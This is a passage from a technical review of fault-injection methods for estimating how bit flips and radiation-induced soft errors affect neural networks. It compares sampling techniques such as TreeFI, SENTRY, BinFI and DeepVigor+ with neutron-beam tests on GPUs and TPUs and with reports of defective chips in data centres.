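next margin = goal + 4 × P × (1 − P) × (E/3 − goal)

Otherwise, they use the goal margin immediately. When P is close to 0 or 1, the formula also gives roughly the goal margin, because a narrow margin requires fewer injections there. When P is 0.5, the formula gives a third of the current margin.

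Their worked example estimates the failure fraction of ResNet-20 to within one point at 99% confidence:

| Round | p in the formula | Planned margin | Faults so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 points | 670 | 1.32% ± 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.32% | 1 point | 876 | 1.28% ± 0.98 |

The true figure is 1.16%, so the estimate is close, but it is based on only about 11 failures. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rare failures, runs from 0.60% to 2.69%. Its upper end is 1.4 points above the estimate, so the campaign stopped a little short of its goal.

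Averaged over ten runs, the method needed 980 faults, 94% fewer than the 16,625 in a one-step campaign. The larger sample would have given a margin of about 0.2 points, which is tighter than planned, so most of the saving comes from stopping at the planned precision. For a target margin of 0.1 points, the iterative method used 69,959 faults and the one-step method used 1,517,100. An older iterative method, which halves the margin at each step, needed 80,734.

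The iterative method saves almost no injections when the fault list is short and the goal is strict. With a goal of 0.01 points, it injects 99.7% of the 27,648 possible faults in the first layer of ResNet-20. In a MobileNetV2 layer with 26 million possible faults, it injects about 24% of them, compared with 86% for the one-step method.

The paper also overstates one of its reductions. For layer-by-layer estimates in MobileNetV2, it reports needing 41,891 faults instead of 14,894,400, a reduction of 99.7%. But the larger number is for a campaign that estimates every bit position within every layer. A one-step campaign that estimates only layers needs 838,988 faults, so the reduction is 95%.

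A more serious weakness of the stopping rule is that the measured margin is zero whenever the first round finds no failures, and the paper does not correct for this. In its experiments on bit positions, the campaigns for harmless bits end after one round. That happened to be safe because the goal was a margin of one point, and about 670 faults without a failure put the failure fraction below 0.7% at 99% confidence. For a goal of 0.1 points, the researchers start with a three-point margin, which takes about 1,850 faults. If none of those causes a failure, the true fraction could still be as high as 0.25%, but the campaign would stop and report a margin of zero.

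Campaigns with unusually few failures also stop sooner. After 670 faults, the measured margin is below one percentage point if six or fewer have failed. With a true failure fraction of 1.16%, about a third of campaigns meet this condition, and their estimates are all 0.9% or less. Basing the stopping rule on a Wilson interval would remove the false zeros, but campaigns would still tend to stop on low results.

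### Grouping faults by the value they corrupt

Because the effect of a flip depends on the original value, the sampling method in *TreeFI* divides the faults in each layer and bit position into smaller groups:

1. **Record the values.** The experimenter runs the network without faults and counts how often each value occurs in each layer. For weight faults, the values are already in memory.
2. **Form the groups.** For each bit, the software calculates how much a flip would change each value. A regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly cuts a range where the data change most, then divides the values into intervals. It produced at most about 15 per bit.
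3. **Score the groups.** Each interval gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change.
4. **Allocate the injections.** The number for each interval is proportional to W × √(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of values that fall in it.
5. **Combine the results.** The failure fraction for the bit is the sum of W × (measured failure fraction) over all intervals.

The score comes from an S-shaped curve:

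r = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(d − b)))

Here d is the average logarithm of the change, and b is the logarithm of γ times the largest fault-free value in the layer. The experimenter chooses γ, which sets how large a change has to be to count as risky, and s, which sets how sharply the curve rises. A change of γ times the largest fault-free value gets r = 0.5. With s = 2, a change ten times that size gets 0.88, and a change one hundredth of that size gets 0.02.

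The square root in step 4 is greatest at r = 0.5 and falls to zero at r = 0 and r = 1. Flips with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most injections, while flips that almost certainly do nothing or almost certainly cause a failure get few.

Step 5 corrects for this uneven sampling. Suppose 90% of a layer's values lie near zero, and none of 100 flips there causes a failure. Among the other 10% of values, 60 of 300 flips cause a failure. The raw share is 60 out of 400, or 15%, but the correct estimate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

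The table gives the number of injections needed for a one-point margin of error at 99% confidence in each layer and bit position. RepVGG-A0 is a convolutional image classifier, and the DeiT networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

| Network and faults | Data-aware | Iterative | TreeFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, activations | 740,354 | 979,021 | 34,934 |
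| RepVGG-A0, activations | 1,812,919 | 2,173,770 | 103,552 |
| DeiT-Small, activations | 1,749,489 | – | 24,254 |
| ResNet8, weights | 753,050 | 1,043,629 | 79,426 |
| RepVGG-A0, weights in 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 1,560,584 | 62,063 |
| DeiT-Tiny, weights in 6 layers | 310,446 | 694,557 | 48,465 |

On ResNet8 activations, TreeFI took 28 minutes, compared with 7 hours 13 minutes for data-aware sampling and 9 hours 35 minutes for iterative sampling. TreeFI saves less on weights, where it needs 6.4 to 17.9 times fewer injections than data-aware sampling, because weights vary less than activations and so benefit less from grouping.

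To check the method, the researchers injected every activation fault in ResNet8, using 5,000 images, and compared the results with 15 TreeFI campaigns that drew different random faults. TreeFI identified the same layers and bits as most vulnerable, and its average errors were within the one-point target. Its errors were also smaller than the older methods' in the most failure-prone layers and in bit 30.

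The tree probably contributes little to that advantage in accuracy. When the researchers applied the weighting in step 5 to the data-aware results for DeiT-Tiny, the two methods' results agreed. A plain random sample of all the activations would not need this correction, because common values would already appear more often. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the large reduction in injections than for the claim that the older methods are inaccurate.

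Nobody has checked the weight results against exhaustive injection. They agree with the older methods to within 0.044 points on average, but most bits never cause a failure, so any method gets those right. An average gap of 0.044 points across 32 bit positions could come from a single bit that is off by 1.4 points.

A poor choice of s can also spoil the result. Of the 88 combinations of s and γ tested on ResNet8 activations, 28 missed the one-point target for at least one layer and bit. Every combination with s of 3 or less met the target, but when s was 16 or more, only three of the γ values met it. A very sharp curve pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, so some groups get too few injections to reveal that their score was wrong. The default of s = 2 looks safe, but the evidence comes from one small network with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

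### Working down from the network to its parts

The result of one campaign can also supply p for the next. Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, did this for vision transformers. They tested the weights of ViT-Tiny, a model with 5.5 million parameters that classifies satellite images, in four stages:

| Stage | p in the formula | Target | Faults per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.5 | 1 point at 99% confidence | 16,538 |
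| 15 layers | 0.03, from the first stage | 2 points at 95% | About 280 |
| 25 components of the most vulnerable layers | 0.04, from the layer stage | 3 points at 95% | 116 to 164 |
| 32 bit positions | 0.001, 0.05 or 0.86, set in advance | 3 points at 95% | About 5, 200 or 514 |

A fault counted as a failure if it clearly lowered accuracy on 1,000 test images. The first stage gave a failure fraction of 2.93% ± 0.34, and nearly all the failures were catastrophic.

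The headline reduction, a factor of 10,700, compares the first stage with injecting all 176.8 million possible faults, and that stage uses only the ordinary formula with p = 0.5. The new part of the method, which reuses the measured p, reduces the number of injections by a much smaller factor. The paper compares 280 faults per layer with about 16,500, but the smaller figure also allows a wider margin of error, two percentage points at 95% confidence instead of one at 99%. With p = 0.5 and the wider margin, a large layer would need about 2,400 faults, so reusing the measured p gives a reduction of 8.6 times.

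The method is less precise than planned when part of the network fails much more often than average. The final normalization layer, just before the classifier, had a failure fraction of 11.1% instead of the assumed 3%, so its margin was 3.7 points instead of the planned two. The published margins for small layers are also too narrow, because Bhaduri and colleagues set N to the number of parameters instead of the number of bits. In the component stage, the same layer had 10 failures in 116 tests, with a published margin of 4.3 points. The layer has 384 parameters but 12,288 bits, so the correct margin is 5.1 points.

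Both samples still suggest that this layer is unusually vulnerable, and that most of its failures come from bits other than bit 30. Bit 30 causes about 96% of failures across the whole network, but it is only one bit in 32, so it can contribute at most 3.1 of the 11.1 points in the normalization layer. The bit stage missed this because it averaged each bit over all layers.

Another reason the bit stage is the weakest part is that the researchers tested each fraction bit only about five times, because they assumed that flips in these bits are almost always harmless. Five harmless flips are compatible with a failure fraction of up to 45%. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and in a larger model, ViT-Small, they injected 4,600 faults into the fraction bits without causing a failure.

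The overall 2.93% should also be read with caution, because the software first picks a tensor at random, regardless of its size. A tensor of 192 normalization values therefore gets as many faults as a weight matrix hundreds of times larger. As with the layers of LeNet-5, drawing evenly over all bits would match a real memory better.

### Using fewer images instead of fewer faults

The number of runs in a campaign is the number of faults multiplied by the number of inputs, so experimenters can also reduce it by using fewer inputs. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) looked for images that a network barely classifies correctly or barely gets wrong, since a small error can easily change the answer. They measured the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label for each image, which takes one fault-free run, and kept the images with intermediate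 distances.

With ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, 785 faults were critical, meaning they changed the network's answer for at least one of the 10,000 test images. A selected set of 211 images revealed 784 of these faults, while 211 random images revealed 507. At one millisecond per run, testing 16,640 faults would take about an hour with the selected images, compared with almost two days with all 10,000. The selection worked less well for MobileNetV2, where 14% of the images revealed only 1,122 of 1,614 critical faults.

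Borderline images are useful for finding which faults can ever do harm, but unsuitable for estimating how often faults change the network's answer, because that happens more often on them than on typical images. Bellarmino and colleagues found that random images estimate this rate accurately, while the hardest images overstate it.

### Searching for critical bits

Random sampling is a poor way to list the dangerous bits that an engineer needs to protect. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) searches for them with far fewer injections than an exhaustive campaign. It relies on most operations in a network being monotonic, meaning that a larger change at the input produces at least as large a change at the output. So if flipping one bit does no harm, flipping a lower bit should do none either.

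BinFI handles one output value of one operation at a time:

1. Separate the bits that are 0, which increase the value when flipped, from the bits that are 1, which decrease it.
2. Flip the middle bit of one list and run the rest of the network.
3. If the final answer changes, mark all the higher bits in that list as critical and continue among the lower ones. If it doesn't change, mark the lower bits as harmless and continue among the higher ones.
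4. Stop at the boundary between critical and harmless bits, then repeat with the other list.

For a 32-bit fixed-point number, BinFI needs about six injections instead of 31. In a comparison with exhaustive injection on two steering models and two image classifiers, with ten inputs each, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical were. Random injection with the same number of trials found about 19% of the critical bits.

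The search goes wrong when a large error can cancel itself out. Suppose an error x spreads along two paths, and their combined effect on the output is

2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

An error of 2 then has no effect, but an error of 0.5 changes the output by −0.5. BinFI would test the larger error, classify it as harmless and skip the smaller one. This seldom matters in most networks. But in a version of AlexNet with an older, non-monotonic type of normalization, only 76.4% of the bits that BinFI marked as critical were critical, although it still found 98.8% of the critical bits.

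Even a fifth of an exhaustive campaign can take too long. Exhaustive injection for one operation in VGG16 and a single image would have taken more than 276,000 hours, so Chen and colleagues tested only the first 100 values. The list of critical bits applies only to the input they used. They say that random injection is more efficient for measuring just the overall failure fraction.

*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) samples faults at random but favours those that seem likely to cause failures. It sets the chance of selecting each weight or activation using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in that value. The share of critical faults among those injected was up to 15 times as high as with uniform sampling, and reached up to 60% within the first 100 faults. The 60% figure measures how well the search finds critical faults, not how often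 a random fault causes a failure. To estimate that rate from such a sample, an experimenter would have to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection.

In *Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN*, Zhang, Itsuji and colleagues aimed to use machine learning to predict the vulnerability of every parameter from a small number of injections. According to Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, setting up the prediction model takes considerable effort.

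### Replacing most injections with analysis

Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, avoid injecting most faults at all. Many different bit flips have the same kind of effect on a neuron, which is to raise or lower its output by some amount. It is enough to find out how large that amount has to be to change the network's answer, and then count the flips that exceed it:

1. For one neuron, calculate how much every possible flip in its inputs would change its output, and round each change to a power of two.
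2. Run the network a few times with different amounts added to the neuron's output, to find the smallest increase and the smallest decrease that change the classification.
3. Calculate the share of flips from step 1 that go beyond either limit.

For example, a neuron with ten 32-bit inputs has 320 possible flips. Suppose the network's answer changes when the neuron's output rises by at least 4 or falls by at least 8. If nine of the flips shift the output that far, the failure fraction is 9/320, or 2.8%. Finding these two limits takes about six runs of the network, while testing every flip would take 320. For a fault in a weight, the researchers apply the same procedure to the whole channel that uses the weight.

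They also sample, typically analysing 10% of the channels in each layer and a few neurons or weights in each of those channels. Analysing each of six image classifiers took 9 to 46 minutes on an A100 GPU and needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer network runs than data-aware sampling.

The faster method is substantially less accurate. The researchers compared their unsampled analysis with exhaustive weight injection in 15% of the channels, and the average error per channel was 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points. They consider anything below one point acceptable, but that is large relative to the failure fractions for whole networks, which were only 1.19% to 2.76%. Averaging over many channels will cancel some of the errors, but not those caused by treating every very large change as a failure. Some of these changes do no harm, so counting them always pushes the estimate up.

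Ahmadilivani and colleagues calculate the figure for a whole network by averaging its layers equally, so a small layer counts as much as one with a thousand times as many weights. The ​figure is therefore also not quite the chance that a random fault causes a failure. The method is suitable for quickly identifying layers or networks that are much worse than others. It doesn't provide a confidence interval, and its error is too large for a failure rate in a safety case.

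### Comparing the methods

The savings in the table have different baselines, so a larger factor does not mean a better method.

| Method | What it provides | Reported saving | Check against a full campaign | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-aware sampling | Failure fraction for each layer and bit | 207,837 faults instead of 4,885,760 | Yes, by layer | p is too low for a bit that matters |
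| Iterative sampling | Failure fraction for any chosen group | 980 faults instead of 16,625 | Yes, for two networks | Stopping too early after few or no failures |
| TreeFI | Failure fraction for each layer and bit | 34,934 faults instead of 740,354 | Yes, for activations in ResNet8 | A sharp risk curve starves some groups of injections |
| SENTRY | Failure fractions for layers, components and bits | About 26,000 faults instead of 176.8 million | No | p from one stage does not fit the next |
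| DEAR-CNN | Faults that change at least one answer | 211 images instead of 10,000 | Yes for images, with a sample of faults | Using the hard images to estimate a failure fraction |
| ISimDL | Examples of critical faults | Up to 15 times as many critical faults per injection | Compared with random sampling | Mistaking the share found for a failure fraction |
| BinFI | Nearly all critical bits for one input | About a fifth of the exhaustive injections | Yes | Large errors that cancel out |
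| DeepVigor+ | Approximate failure fractions for channels, layers and networks | 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer runs than data-aware sampling | Yes, for weights in 15% of channels | Errors almost as large as the failure fraction |

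## Comparing injection results with radiation tests of real devices

Checking a sampling method against a complete campaign shows whether the method gives the right figure for a list of faults, but not whether real faults resemble those on the list. For soft errors, researchers can test the resemblance by putting a working chip in a particle beam, which causes faults by the same physical process as natural radiation but up to a billion times as fast.

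### From neutrons to a failure rate

Most of these tests use neutrons. The ChipIR laboratory in England and LANSCE at Los Alamos produce beams with a mix of energies similar to that of atmospheric neutrons. The chip runs the same program repeatedly, and a host computer compares each output with the golden run. If the program hangs, monitoring software restarts it. If the host stops responding, a remote-controlled switch turns the power off and on again. The experimenter counts SDCs and DUEs separately and divides each count by the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre while the program was running.

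Suppose a chip produces 50 wrong outputs in 24 hours, in a beam of 3.5 million neutrons per cm² per second. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Neutrons received:** 3.5 million × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.02 × 10¹¹ per cm².
2. **Cross-section:** 50 / (3.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². This is the area of an imaginary target that would give the same count if every neutron hitting it caused an error.
3. **Natural rate:** about 13 neutrons per cm² arrive each hour at sea level, and 13 × 1.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ errors per hour.
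4. **FIT:** multiplying by a billion hours gives about 2 FIT.

With only 50 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.8 FIT. The beam test measures the combined effect of the raw fault rate, the size of each component and the failure fraction, so the calculation doesn't need separate figures for them. The result applies only to this chip running this program, and it leaves out other causes of soft errors, such as alpha particles from the packaging.

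A FIT rate also assumes that the chip runs the program continuously. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rate therefore does not depend on running time, although a slower program still has more failures per completed task.

The beam must not be so intense that several faults combine in ways they never would in nature. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the rate below one observed error per 1,000 runs. Many more faults are masked than cause errors, so some runs probably contained two faults, but two harmful faults in the same run would be very rare.

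One hour at the flux in the example corresponds to about 110,000 years at sea level, a ratio that can be used to check published exposure times. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 266 hours of beam time represent more than 258 billion years. At the paper's stated flux, the correct figure is 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

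### Deciding what counts as one error

A neutron that corrupts a stored weight may spoil hundreds of outputs before the software reloads the model. The experimenter can count this as one error or as hundreds, and the choice changes the FIT rate. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes how earlier tests differed in this way on boards that combine an FPGA with a processor running Linux. One team counted consecutive wrong outputs as a single error, while another switched the power off and on after every failure.

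The same paper argues for counting crashes and corrupted inferences separately, because each needs its own monitor, recovery procedure and exposure figure. It also warns against inferring the origin of a fault from the action that fixed it. Restarting the board, for example, may clear an error in the processor, accelerator or external memory.

The usual division into masked faults, SDCs and DUEs can be too coarse for a real device. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, used electromagnetic pulses instead of radiation and found four outcomes: no change in accuracy, a small loss, a severe loss that lasted until they reloaded the model, and a hang that required a power cycle. Both kinds of accuracy loss would normally count as SDC. The researchers caution that their results do not predict soft-error rates in use.

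### What each method can see

A beam strikes the whole chip, including schedulers, pipeline registers and other circuits that software cannot reach. It can also reveal physical damage. For example, beam tests can check for latch-up, a particle-induced short circuit that can destroy a chip, while bit-flip injection cannot. Loureiro Coelho, Fernandes Dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiation-Induced Effects on Embedded GPUs Executing Large Machine Learning Models*, report no latch-up in heavy-ion tests of Nvidia's TX2 at up to 80 °C.

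In a radiation test, however, the experimenter sees only the output and usually cannot tell where the particle struck. The experimenter also cannot repeat the same fault on another image or on a protected version of the network. The chip has to exist already, and errors accumulate slowly. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues observed fewer than ten per hour in their simplest test programs. Injection is much better for tracing an error, trying many inputs or testing an unfinished design.

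A beam can also hit more than the experimenter intended. In tests of Nvidia's Kepler-generation K40 GPU, a beam 2 cm wide covered the processor but missed the main memory. On the newer Volta-generation V100, the memory is too close to the processor for the beam to miss it. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore tested the V100 only with ECC switched on.

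As with comparisons between injection levels, an injection campaign may predict the wrong number of failures per hour but still give the right ratio of SDCs to crashes or rank designs correctly.

### Critical errors with and without ECC

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2022) tested the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the image classifier ResNet on the K40, and the detector YOLOv3 with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers on the V100. Each network ran in the beam for at least 24 hours, excluding restarts. The table gives the share of SDCs that were critical, meaning they changed the classification or the detected objects.

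| Network and GPU | Critical share of SDCs, ECC off | Critical share of SDCs, ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1, K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN, K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3 with 16-bit numbers, V100 | – | 21% |
| YOLOv3 with 32-bit numbers, V100 | – | 27% |

The ECC in these GPUs corrects single flipped bits in registers, caches and shared memory, but not faults in arithmetic or control circuits. To see which errors remain, the researchers also ran plain matrix multiplications in the beam. Most SDCs affected more than one number in the result matrix. ECC removed many of the errors that affected a single number or line, but errors that filled a rectangle remained. The researchers attribute the rectangles to faults in scheduling or in the coordination of threads, and think this pattern may be the most harmful to a network.

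ECC could raise the critical share of SDCs without adding critical errors if it removed mostly harmless ones, but the published figures don't quite fit this explanation. According to the paper, ECC lowered the SDC rate by 21% for YOLOv1, 13.6% for Faster R-CNN and 22% for ResNet. For every 100 SDCs in YOLOv1 without ECC, there would then be 79 with ECC, but the number of critical ones would rise from 8 to 48, a sixfold increase that ECC has no obvious way of causing.

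The figures make more sense if the SDC rates with ECC were 21%, 13.6% and 22% *of* the original rates. Critical SDCs would then go from 8 to 13 for YOLOv1 and from 5 to about 3 for Faster R-CNN. This would fit the paper's conclusion that ECC hardly reduces critical errors and its statement that ECC can cut the overall error rate by an order of magnitude. Either way, critical failures per hour are a better measure of how much ECC helps than the critical share.

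In the 2021 study, which tested mostly scientific programs, the K40's SDC rate was up to 21 times as high without ECC as with it. ECC also raised DUE rates, by up to a factor of five in the 2021 study and by up to 30% for the networks in the 2022 study. When ECC finds two flipped bits in the same word, it cannot correct them and stops the program, which turns a possible SDC into a DUE. DUEs were more common than SDCs in every network configuration in the 2022 study, so the reduction in SDCs may overstate the benefit of ECC for a system that has to stay available.

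### Injecting more realistic faults

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce the V100's critical errors with a modified version of NVBitFI, the instruction-level injector. They used four kinds of fault:

- a single flipped bit in one instruction's result
- a random value in place of one result
- random values in a whole warp of 32 threads
- zeros in a whole warp

The last two imitate patterns from earlier RTL simulations, in which one fault in a shared circuit corrupts every thread in a warp. For YOLOv3, the researchers injected 2,000 faults of each kind for each number format.

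Injecting a single bit flip into a matrix multiplication always corrupted exactly one number in the result, whereas most errors in the beam corrupted more than one. Injecting random values into a whole warp usually produced a rectangle of corrupted numbers. Without tensor cores, this happened in 99% of cases with 16-bit numbers and 95% with 32-bit numbers.

With YOLOv3, random values caused the highest percentages of critical SDCs. With 32-bit numbers, these were 39.0% for a single thread and 50.1% for a whole warp. With 16-bit numbers, they were 26.9% and 45.7%. Single bit flips and zeros usually did not change the output. In the 32-bit version, only 2.9% of single flips and 4.0% of zeros did.

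The researchers report that combining the four kinds of fault gave a critical percentage very close to the beam's. That percentage was 8.66 times the figure for single flips alone with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times with 16-bit numbers. This is strong evidence that single flips at this level understate how common critical errors are, but weaker evidence that the combined faults are realistic.

One reason for caution is that the researchers injected faults only into video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam test, because using every frame would have taken too long. Such frames are probably easier to disturb than average, like the borderline images that *DEAR-CNN* selects. With all the frames, injection might have produced fewer critical errors than the beam did. The comparison between fault types is fairer because all four types were tested on the same frames. Single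 flips rarely caused critical errors, even on these frames.

The result also depends on the mix of faults. The researchers injected equal numbers of each of the four kinds instead of weighting them by how often they occur in the hardware. Since the percentage of faults that were critical ranged from a few percent for one kind to about 50% for another, some mix would match almost any beam result in between.

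The percentages are also hard to compare because the beam results are shares of SDCs, while the paper presents its injection results as shares of all injected faults. With 32-bit numbers, 25.7% of all injected faults changed the output, and more than 90% of those were random values. At least 39% of the SDCs from random values were critical, whichever denominator the paper used. So at least 36% of all injected SDCs were critical, compared with 27% in the beam. The choice of frames could explain much of that gap.

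The study cannot show whether injection predicts the number of failures per hour, because it gives only relative beam rates to protect commercially sensitive data. It does show that an engineer who compares only the fractions of injected flips that change the output can choose the version with the higher SDC rate in the beam. The 16-bit version of YOLOv3 had a lower SDC rate in the beam than the 32-bit version, which uses more of the chip. But single injected flips changed the output of the 16-bit version more than three times as often (9.3% against 2.9%).

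### Predicting failures per hour

In the 2021 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested absolute rates directly. They ran 15 programs, including YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, on Kepler and Volta GPUs for a total of 1,224 hours in the beam. They then predicted each program's failure rate with a version of the FIT formula described earlier, adding up the contributions of instruction types as well as memories. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020) had used a similar approach.

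The researchers measured the failure fractions with SASSIFI and NVBitFI, injecting at least 4,000 faults per program. For instructions, they replaced component size with a measure of how many threads and instructions the GPU handled at once. To measure the FIT of each unit, they ran small test programs on a GPU in the beam. One filled the registers with a known pattern, waited a second and counted the flipped bits. Others repeated a single operation, such as addition, 100 million times in each thread.

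These tests showed that fault rates vary widely between hardware units. On the K40, integer operations failed about four times as often as 32-bit floating-point ones. On Volta, tensor cores failed 12 times as often as the most vulnerable ordinary arithmetic instruction. An injection campaign that treats every executed instruction as equally likely to suffer a fault would miss these differences.

Most of the predicted SDC rates were within a factor of five of the rates measured in the beam, and 25 of the 38 predictions were too low. That accuracy is good enough for a rough estimate but not for a safety limit, since a predicted 3 FIT could actually be 15. The agreement also overstates what injection can do alone, because the raw rates used in the predictions came from the same kind of beam as the measurements.

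Some of the errors were much larger. On the K40 without ECC, the SDC rate measured in the beam was 12 times the prediction for YOLOv2 but one-seventh of the prediction for YOLOv3. The predictions therefore overstated YOLOv3's SDC rate relative to YOLOv2's by a factor of 84. These errors may be partly due to the use of failure fractions measured on Volta, which the researchers relied on because the injectors could not reach Nvidia's precompiled libraries on the K40.

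The study's averages hide such cases because underestimates count as positive errors and overestimates as negative ones. Errors of 12 and −7, for example, would average 2.5, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are.

The choice of injector also affected the results. On the same K40, NVBitFI's failure fractions were on average 18% higher than SASSIFI's, and 2.6 times as high for one image-processing program. The two tools work with different versions of Nvidia's compiler, which turn the same source code into different machine instructions.

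Predictions of crashes failed completely. The table shows how many times higher the average DUE rate was in the beam than in the predictions.

| GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| K40 | 120 | 629 |
| V100 | 60 | 46,700 |

Most crashes evidently start in places the fault model leaves out, such as the scheduler, the instruction cache and the communication between the GPU and its host. When ECC is on, the errors it reports also stop programs. The ratio of SDCs to crashes in an instruction-level campaign is therefore almost useless for estimating the ratio in a real GPU, even when the SDC rate is roughly right.

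### Google's tensor processing units

GPUs crash more often than they corrupt results, but this is not true of every accelerator. Google's Coral Edge TPU is a small chip that runs networks on low-power devices using 8-bit integers. Coelho and colleagues connected it by USB to a Raspberry Pi computer outside the beam and found far fewer DUEs than SDCs. They attribute this to the TPU's control software running on the Raspberry Pi. In a finished product, radiation would also reach the host computer, so the ratio applies only to the accelerator.

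In *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications*, Rech Junior and Rech tested eight convolutional networks on TPUs exposed to neutrons. The error rate was high, but most errors changed the numbers only slightly and left the classification or detection intact. Coelho and colleagues likewise found low rates of critical SDCs in six vision transformers.

Size alone did not predict which of the six failed most. Three versions of EfficientFormer had similar SDC rates, although the two larger ones were more than 2.5 times the size of the smallest. Multiplying model size by a constant failure fraction would have ranked them wrongly. ViT-16, which has 16 attention heads per layer, had 5.31 times the SDC rate of ViT-8, which has eight. Attention heads compare different regions of the image. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the number of heads, because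 doubling the size of a single head had little effect. But the two models also divide the image into patches of different sizes, so the number of heads may not explain the whole difference.

To find out which errors cause misclassifications, the team combined the beam with injection. They could not read the TPU's intermediate results, so they ran separate pieces of the models in the beam, saved the wrong outputs and injected them into the complete models. Errors in transformer layers were the most frequent but seldom changed the classification. The patch embedding is the first step and turns pieces of the image into lists of numbers. Errors there changed the classification in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16.

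The researchers suggest duplicating the patch embedding, which needs little computation. Neither method could easily have produced this useful result alone. But the experiment didn't test whether ordinary injection would have found the same weak point, because every injected error had been recorded under the beam.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Loureiro Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) tested TPUs with neutrons, protons and heavy ions, and found that faults corrupt rectangular regions of a layer's output. They built these patterns into TPU-FI, a software injector whose predicted FIT rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the measured rates on average. According to *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection* (2025), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, TPU-FI applies the patterns inside TensorFlow's operations, so it keeps the speed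 of model-level injection.

An error of a factor of 1.7 is much smaller than the factor of five for GPUs, but the researchers tuned the injector with beam data, so an untuned one might be much less accurate. An error of 1.7 may also be too large to rank similar models. If one prediction is 1.7 times too high and another 1.7 times too low, their ratio is off by a factor of almost three.

Researchers are also combining radiation beam tests with more detailed simulation. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) uses neutron and proton beams, hardware simulation and software injection to trace how errors in a TPU's circuits lead to wrong answers.

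### Vision transformers on GPUs and the gap for language models

*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 vision transformers on two Nvidia GPU architectures, with more than 70 hours of neutron tests and 600 hours of software injection. The researchers used the results to design MaxiMals, a method that finds and corrects abnormal values while the network runs. It corrected 90.7% of critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running time.

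That study used the two methods for different purposes and combined their data into a single evaluation instead of using one to test the other. Its main result is therefore about protection and doesn't show whether injection alone would have predicted the failure rates or ranked the 12 models correctly.

There is even less evidence for language models. The closest published test is probably in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), in which Google exposed one of its data-centre TPUs to 67 MeV protons to assess its use in orbit. One program stressed the memory, another stressed the arithmetic units, and a third ran a complete transformer model.

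The chip sometimes produced wrong data without ECC reporting an uncorrectable memory error. The researchers conclude that silent corruption from the logic and the on-chip memory accounted for most of the chip's soft errors. A campaign that injected faults only into the main memory would therefore have missed the most common source. The transformer test was meant to find the dose at which the system fails, so it stopped at the first significant error. It was not designed to measure how often an error changes the model's answer, and the researchers did not compare its results with those from fault injection.

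No published study seems to have tested the same language model with both a beam and fault injection. Chai and colleagues measured the SDC and DUE shares on the A100 by flipping bits only in the registers that instructions read. In the older GPUs, most crashes began elsewhere, so the ratio of crashes to silent errors in language models may be much higher on real hardware than those shares suggest.

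## Comparing injected faults with defective chips in data centres

A particle strike usually makes a healthy chip miscalculate once, while a defective chip can repeat the same error for months even though it passed its factory tests. Engineers learn little about such defective chips from neutron tests, because the beam mostly causes temporary faults in hardware that otherwise works.

### What operators found

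Google and Facebook (now Meta) drew attention to defective chips in data centres in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores at Google that sometimes return wrong results without warning. Hochschild and colleagues found a few such cores per several thousand machines. According to the paper's abstract, a small change to a program can make a mercurial core much more or less reliable.

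Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, tested hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. In one case, files went missing from a database because one machine sometimes calculated a file's size as zero before decompressing it, so the software skipped the file. The machine's logs contained no sign of a fault, but the engineers traced the error to core 59, which gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The failure looked random when the program ran several threads, but on a single thread the same inputs failed every time.

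Dixit and colleagues report that silent corruption in processors is orders of magnitude more common than the one-in-a-million rate assumed in fault-injection studies. Those studies modelled soft errors and left out a more common cause, defective chips, so the gap doesn't show that they were wrong about radiation.

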